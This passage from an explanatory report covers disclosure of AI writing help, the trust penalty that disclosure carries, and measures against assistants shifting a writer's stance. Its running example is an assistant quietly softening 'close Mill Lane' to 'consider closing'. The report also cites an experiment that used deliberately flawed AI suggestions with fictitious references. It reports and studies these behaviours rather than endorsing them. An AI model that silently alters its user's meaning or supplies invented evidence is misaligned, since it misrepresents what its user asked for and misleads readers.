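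| Who can be held responsible? | The academic, the ghostwriter and both companies | Mainly the writer |

The comparison with ghostwriting is weakest on motive. Wyeth wanted doctors to believe particular things about hormones, whereas the provider of an ordinary assistant has no stake in Mill Lane. A slanted assistant would be much more like ghostwriting, because its provider would have chosen the message. It could even be worse in one respect, since the person signing might not know that anyone had a message to promote.

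Disclosure depends most on what the signer knows. An honest guest author could have told readers most of what they needed by writing "DesignWrite drafted this article for Wyeth." Ruth could honestly write "ChatGPT edited this letter" and still leave out the most important change, because she doesn't know about it.

Ruth may also forget what she once knew, as people did in the memory experiment with chatbot ideas. So she should write her disclosure statement on the day she uses the assistant rather than wait for an editor to ask for it.

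Responsibility is harder to share with a chatbot than with a human helper, so only the writer can answer for the text. The ICMJE bars authors from listing chatbots as coauthors because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. A court could question a ghostwriter about why a sentence changed, but a chatbot asked later may just produce a plausible explanation.

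That seems fair if the writer had a practical way to see what changed. Ruth did, because she wrote a complete draft before asking for help and only had to keep it. It is harder on someone who accepted 40 inline suggestions while typing and so never had an unaided version to compare with the result. Wyeth's files became public only after thousands of people had sued, but the records of Ruth's letter might fit in two short documents on her own computer.

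### What honesty costs

People who disclose AI use tend to lose trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found this consistently in 13 experiments, with tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning he or she had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when AI use was disclosed.

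In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Some participants saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw no mention of AI. The average trust score was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it (d = 0.46). With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87, though a replication found the same pattern. Many people would also expect a manager to take personal trouble over a dismissal letter.

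Other researchers have found the penalty too. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments in which 27,491 people rated creative writing and gave lower ratings when they believed AI had written a text or helped with it. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average (d = 0.24), according to the magazine summary *The authenticity penalty*, and none of the researchers' attempts to reduce the effect worked. These experiments are probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the warehouse study, at least for creative work.

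The penalty also depends on what people are writing. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) collected 990 judgements from 261 people on six kinds of communication. Disclosure generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, most of all in social and personal messages. Readers who knew more about AI reacted less strongly. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty whether AI had written the whole message or only helped with it.

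Readers may be right to be wary. In the UK experiment on political paragraphs, AI help made readers' judgements of the writers less accurate. But readers apply this caution only to writers who disclose, so honest writers lose trust they would have kept by not mentioning the assistant.

Staying silent carries a risk, because Schilke and Reimann found in their 2025 experiments that people lose even more trust when someone else exposes their AI use. Let D be the trust a writer loses by disclosing, E the trust lost through exposure, and p the chance of exposure. For a writer who cares only about being trusted, disclosure is the better choice when:

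D < p × E, or p > D ÷ E

Suppose a writer loses twice as much trust when readers discover undisclosed AI help as when the writer discloses it. A writer who only wants to keep readers' trust will then disclose only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. The factor of two is made up, but the chance of discovery is often low, because detectors miss a good deal of AI-assisted text and few readers use them.

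People also have other reasons for not disclosing AI help. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) found that students were less willing to disclose when they feared being judged negatively. Stigma, unclear rules and worries about privacy all increased that fear, and some students thought disclosure would bring closer scrutiny of their work. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent worried that people would think "that I didn't do any work". People who were cautiously open to disclosure generally preferred describing how they had used AI to accepting a simple label.

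Making disclosure compulsory wouldn't remove the penalty, which Schilke and Reimann found for both voluntary and mandatory statements, but it could reduce concealment. *Declaration of AI Assistance*, a policy from a journal on a Thai platform, requires every author to either describe their AI use or declare that they used none. Authors who want to hide their AI use then have to lie, which some people who would leave out a statement won't do.

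The penalty may also shrink as AI use becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann argue that distrust begins when AI use strikes people as unusual, which leads them to question the writer's commitment and sincerity. But in the creative-writing experiments, the penalty stayed about the same while AI improved rapidly, which is evidence against a quick change.

### Three ways to disclose the same letter

Suppose Ruth wrote her letter on 3 November, asked ChatGPT to tidy it, and read the new version without noticing that it had softened her demand. She could disclose the help in three ways.

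The simplest is a yes-or-no label:

> AI-assisted: yes.

She could instead describe what she and the assistant each did:

> I chose the position and wrote the first draft. On 3 November I used ChatGPT to tidy the wording, then read and approved the result.

Or she could keep her draft, her request ("Tidy this letter"), the assistant's reply and the final letter. For the sentence about the lane, the record would show:

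| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Ruth's draft | The council should close Mill Lane to through traffic this year. |
| ChatGPT's version | The council should consider closing Mill Lane to through traffic this year. |
| Letter as sent | The council should consider closing Mill Lane to through traffic this year. |

The label takes a second to add and reveals almost nothing private, but readers can't do much with it. It doesn't distinguish Ruth from someone who typed "write a letter about traffic" and sent whatever came back. Readers would therefore trust her less for work she did herself, and they still wouldn't know which parts to question.

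The description is fairer to Ruth and takes about a minute. Readers learn that the arguments came from a resident, which matters to a councillor deciding how much weight to give them. But the description could mislead readers more than the label does. Although it is accurate, someone who reads that Ruth chose the position and approved the result will reasonably conclude that she only wants the council to consider closing the lane.

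More detailed disclosure may also reduce trust more. Prajod and colleagues had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust scores and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed disclosures. But these also revealed more AI involvement, so readers may have reacted to that rather than to the amount of detail. For lightly edited articles, for example, the one-line disclosure mentioned an "extra layer" of editing, while the detailed one said that AI had supported structure, language and fact-checking.

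Participants also checked the articles' sources more often when they saw a disclosure, especially a detailed one. That may reflect lower trust, but careful readers should check sources anyway. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option to open the details.

Of the three, only the record would show the change to someone who had no reason to suspect it. It is also the worst for privacy. A chat history can include abandoned arguments, a neighbour's medical problems or, for a lawyer, a client's secrets. Publishing it would discourage people from thinking freely with an assistant, and hardly any reader of a local newspaper would open it. Keeping a record of one request is easy, but recording inline suggestions would require software that logs each one.

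Ruth could keep the record herself, without publishing it, and show the relevant part to an editor who had a question. A dishonest writer could fake a draft, so a court might want a copy with reliable dates from the provider, but the provider would then have to store private text for longer. That seems excessive for a letter to a newspaper. But keeping drafts and prompts for a few years is a modest burden for a court filing, a research paper or a news investigation, where a wrong sentence can do real harm.

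For most published writing, a short description with a privately kept record seems the best compromise, provided the description covers the comparison between versions. Journals that ask authors to confirm they have reviewed AI text for accuracy don't cover this, because "consider closing" is not inaccurate. Ruth's statement could read:

> I wrote this letter and used ChatGPT to tidy it. I compared the result with my draft, and my request to the council has not changed.

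She can't honestly sign the second sentence without comparing the two versions, which would give her a good chance of seeing the word "consider". Some people would sign it without looking, as they do with other declarations, but they would have made a specific claim that anyone with the draft could check.

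## Which measures reduce the influence?

Many people won't compare an assistant's version with their own draft unless prompted, so researchers have looked for measures that take less effort from the writer. The easiest is to warn writers that the assistant may change what they say or think.

### Warnings

In their second experiment on slanted suggestions, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. The researchers had expected the earlier warning to work, partly because similar warnings have helped protect people against misinformation. The failure of the later one suggests that learning about the bias doesn't undo its effect, so some participants presumably left with opinions the experiment had changed.

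Röttger and colleagues tested warnings about ordinary assistants. They had 669 people write political paragraphs and edit AI versions, as in their main study. This time, most had to click through a pop-up before editing and again before choosing the version they preferred. One pop-up said that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. Another said that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and a third mentioned all four effects. People who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred 57.8% of them to their own. None of the pop-ups reliably changed either figure.

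The researchers' conclusion that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept these changes seems too strong. A writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate opinions still doesn't know whether it has exaggerated hers, or in which sentence. No readers rated these paragraphs, so the study can't show whether the people who did edit made better corrections after a warning. With only about 160 writers in each group, it could also have missed a five-point rise in editing.

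Some warnings do work in other settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, told people making medical decisions an AI's error rate. People were less likely to follow the AI's incorrect recommendations when the information emphasised its risk of error rather than its accuracy. But a medical recommendation can be plainly wrong, which gives people something definite to watch for. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. People in a conversation know the arguments come from the chatbot, which may make those arguments easier to discount than suggestions that continue a person's own sentence.

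Specific warnings may also work better than general ones. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading did not reduce a misleading article's influence on people's reasoning. A fuller advance warning made people trust AI information less in general, but only correcting the article's claims significantly reduced its influence.

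Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might have to appear alongside the biased suggestions. For example, Ruth's assistant could tell her, "Your draft asked the council to close the lane, and this version asks it to consider closing it." It could also tell her how often it changes a writer's position, or that its suggestions oppose the view she has just expressed. Neither experiment with writers tested warnings like these.

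### Choosing a draft that matches the writer

If warnings don't get people to correct the text, a provider could try to supply text that needs less correcting. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways of making AI versions less likely to make writers seem more extreme, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. The assistants worked from the writers' bullet points, the kind of input that had produced the largest effect. Without either intervention, the assistants' versions made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale.

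The researchers' simpler method was to add 113 words to the prompt, telling the model that AI help makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should not distort the writer's stance. The added extremity fell to 6.2 points, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The instruction may help a little, but most of the effect remained.

The other method produced several drafts and picked one:

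1. The researchers used reader ratings from their main study to train a model that predicts what stance readers will see in a paragraph, from 0 to 100.
2. They trained a second model to predict, from the bullet points alone, what stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph.
3. For each new set of bullet points, the assistant wrote ten candidate paragraphs.
4. Software picked the candidate whose predicted extremity best matched the writer's.

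Extremity here means distance from the neutral midpoint, 50. If s is the predicted stance of a candidate and t is the predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph, the mismatch is:

δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

The software scored each candidate by multiplying the size of δ by 0.688 if the candidate was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too mild, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme. It then picked the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose the prediction for Ruth's own paragraph is 80, an extremity of 30. A candidate at 88 is 8 points too extreme and scores 8 × 0.688 ≈ 5.5. A candidate at 70 is 10 points too mild and scores 10 × 0.448 ≈ 4.5, so the software picks it even though it is further from Ruth's position.

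The formula compares only the strength of the positions, not their direction. A candidate at 20, arguing just as firmly for keeping the lane open, would have a mismatch of 0. An assistant is unlikely to write that from Ruth's reasons for closing the lane, but a tool meant to catch reversed conclusions would need a different formula.

This method cut the added extremity to 3.4 points, less than half its previous level. But the share of cases in which writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%.

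The likely reason is that readers get several impressions from the same words. "The council should close Mill Lane this year" sounds more extreme than "the council might look at closing Mill Lane", but also clearer and more confident. In readers' ratings, extremity had a correlation of 0.60 with confidence and 0.52 with clarity. When the software picked milder drafts, the assistant's boosts to confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%. How knowledgeable writers seemed was less closely tied to extremity, and the assistant's boost to it shrank by about 17%.

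The wanted and unwanted changes may still be separable despite these correlations. The software could only choose among drafts the assistant had already written, and a model trained to state moderate opinions clearly might do better. Some of the drop in preference may also come from the assistant writing the drafts in sets of five instead of one at a time. Picking one of the ten drafts at random for some writers would have shown how large this effect was.

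Preference tuning rewards the text people like, and people liked the more distorted text better. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to build less distorting assistants unless someone finds a way around this trade-off. Customers might come to value such an assistant more over time, especially if they have had to defend a position they never held, and a law firm or newspaper might pay extra for one. But providers won't discover that demand from ratings people give as soon as they see the text.

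### Writing first and asking later

Writers can also try coming up with their own ideas before they consult the assistant. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people listed ideas to support claims, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain health conditions. Some used a language model from the start, and others came up with ideas alone first. Those who started alone had ideas that overlapped less with the model's, and they rated their ownership of the result at 4.99 out of 7, compared with 3.97 for the others. Some of the lower overlap is automatic, because people can't copy ideas from a model they haven't consulted yet. Starting alone did not make each person's ideas significantly more varied.

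The benefit may depend on having enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they were on a city council. A company had contaminated the water and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay explaining their decision. They could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments drawn from the documents.

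| Chatbot access | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored higher. The individual differences between groups at 30 minutes could be due to chance, but the effect of the chatbot's timing clearly depended on how long people had. People who began alone used the extra 20 minutes to add about two arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, while those who had it from the start added almost none.

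Writing alone first didn't stop people from adopting the chatbot's ideas. Of the 48 people who had 30 minutes and got the chatbot at the end, 15 made their essays less one-sided once they could use it. Eight of these had argued only against the company's offer, and they added an average of about two points in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's answers. These changes could reflect better reasoning or a weakened position, but we can't tell which because Zhi and colleagues graded the arguments without comparing them with what the writers believed.

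Writers who first write a draft alone can compare it with the AI-assisted version, but only if they go back to it. The writers Röttger and colleagues studied all had such a draft and still left most AI paragraphs unedited.

Handing a finished draft to an assistant can also remove some of what made it distinctive. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced stories in six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, people did the planning, drafting, reviewing or revising, and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. The researchers scored how much the final stories differed in meaning from others on the same prompt. Stories written entirely by AI scored about 0.19. The score was 0.28 when people wrote the draft, 0.36 when they wrote the plan and 0.40 when they did the revisions. When people only reviewed the drafts and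 left the changes to AI, it was 0.21, about the same as with AI alone.

People's drafts started out about as varied as AI drafts based on people's plans, but lost more variety when AI revised them. This suggests that writers who want to keep a text distinctive should decide what it will say and make the final changes themselves. The evidence is indirect because the texts were short stories passed between strangers and the model is old. Among the four arrangements that mixed human and AI work, readers gave the stories that people revised the lowest average creativity score, although that difference could be due to chance.

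Users can also ask the assistant for comments instead of text. This keeps its wording out of the document, but not its ideas. The assistants in Kumar and colleagues' experiment gave only short comments, and essays by people with one assistant still became slightly more alike. One participant asked ChatGPT to help organise the benefits of following the news and received a categorised list of arguments. None of the assistants wrote the essay text, so the experiment can't show how much safer comments are than text.

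Using two assistants with different roles seemed to prevent that convergence. It may not protect a writer's stance, though, because an assistant from a second company may make the same changes as the first. Two assistants can also be distracting. One of Kumar's participants said suggestions from both made them feel "less focused and less sure about my direction".

### Making writers look at each change

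Word processors can track changes, letting the writer accept or reject each edit. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a similar process with 129 students who had each written a short research proposal. The students received eight AI suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another drew an illogical conclusion from possible results. Half of the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a reason for each decision.

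Students who had to give reasons accepted an average of 41% of the four flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for other students. General reluctance to accept suggestions can't explain this, because they accepted more of the sound suggestions than other students did (86% compared with 81%).

Separate accept and reject buttons seem to do much less on their own. Of the students who used them without giving reasons, 30.8% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32.3% of a third group, who could accept everything at once. The comparison is rough because a software error prevented the third group from selecting several individual suggestions. Still, it suggests that tracked changes may not help much, since a writer in a hurry can accept each edit without thinking.

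Giving reasons takes time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time spent on the decisions was about five minutes when they gave reasons and two minutes when they didn't. Many of the reasons were also thin. For example, one student's reason for accepting the false theory was "extra evidence always nice".

Unlike the flawed suggestions, a change of stance often contains no mistakes. "Consider closing" is good English and a reasonable thing to ask of a council, so Ruth could easily find a reason to accept it, though she would at least have to read it first.

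Other designs are mostly proposals, supported by reasoning about how they would work. Suppose Ruth's assistant changes "close" to "consider closing", adds an invented traffic count, and suggests a point about cyclists that she then puts in her own words.

| Design | "Consider closing" | Invented traffic count | Point about cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked changes | Shows the old and new wording | Shows the addition | Misses it |
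| Highlighting AI-written words | Highlights the change but not what Ruth wrote | Highlights it | Misses it |
| Edits confined to marked errors | Prevents it, unless the assistant marks "close" as an error | Prevents it | Prevents it, because the assistant offers no ideas |
| Automatic citation checks | Miss it | Miss it, unless it comes with a reference | Miss it |

Tracked changes work best when there are few of them. If an assistant rewrites the whole letter, nearly every line will be marked, and Ruth may stop reading the marks. Limiting the assistant to correcting errors avoids this. It would return a list of errors and corrections, and ordinary software would apply them and copy everything else exactly, so the model couldn't alter a sentence it hadn't listed. But the assistant could no longer reorganise or shorten a text, so this design suits a finished legal brief better than a rough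 draft.

Automatic citation checks would catch many invented cases and papers, but they can miss references pieced together from real ones, as İlter's check did, and real sources that don't support the claim. A second model with a checklist like Kaliutau's is more promising for catching changes of meaning.

Researchers often judge writing tools by whether people feel that the text is their own. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that attaching AI comments to specific parts of a text improved writers' sense of agency and ownership. Studies of personalised assistants disagree. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people relied more on an assistant that used passages they had highlighted, and their ownership scores averaged 3.72, compared with 4.80 for people whose assistant lacked this feature. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that personalisation increased ownership, though it was highest when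 people wrote unaided. But a feeling of ownership is weak evidence that an assistant had little influence, as the experiments with inline suggestions showed.

### What providers ask of their models

Providers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the rules. Within limits set by OpenAI, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

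By that standard, a model asked to tidy a letter shouldn't weaken the letter's demand. But "tidy this letter" doesn't specify which changes to make, and the model might treat a more diplomatic tone as part of tidying.

Researchers could test whether models follow such a rule by listing the main claims in a set of drafts, asking a model for light edits, and counting how many claims become stronger, weaker or reversed. The experiments on grammar edits and scientific paraphrases are similar, but they weren't designed to test whether models follow a provider's rules, and they used models from before the October revision. Röttger and colleagues' explicit instruction to preserve the writer's stance had little effect, so a published principle alone is not good evidence that a model will preserve that stance. OpenAI may get better results by training its models to follow the principle, and a test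 like this could measure whether it does.
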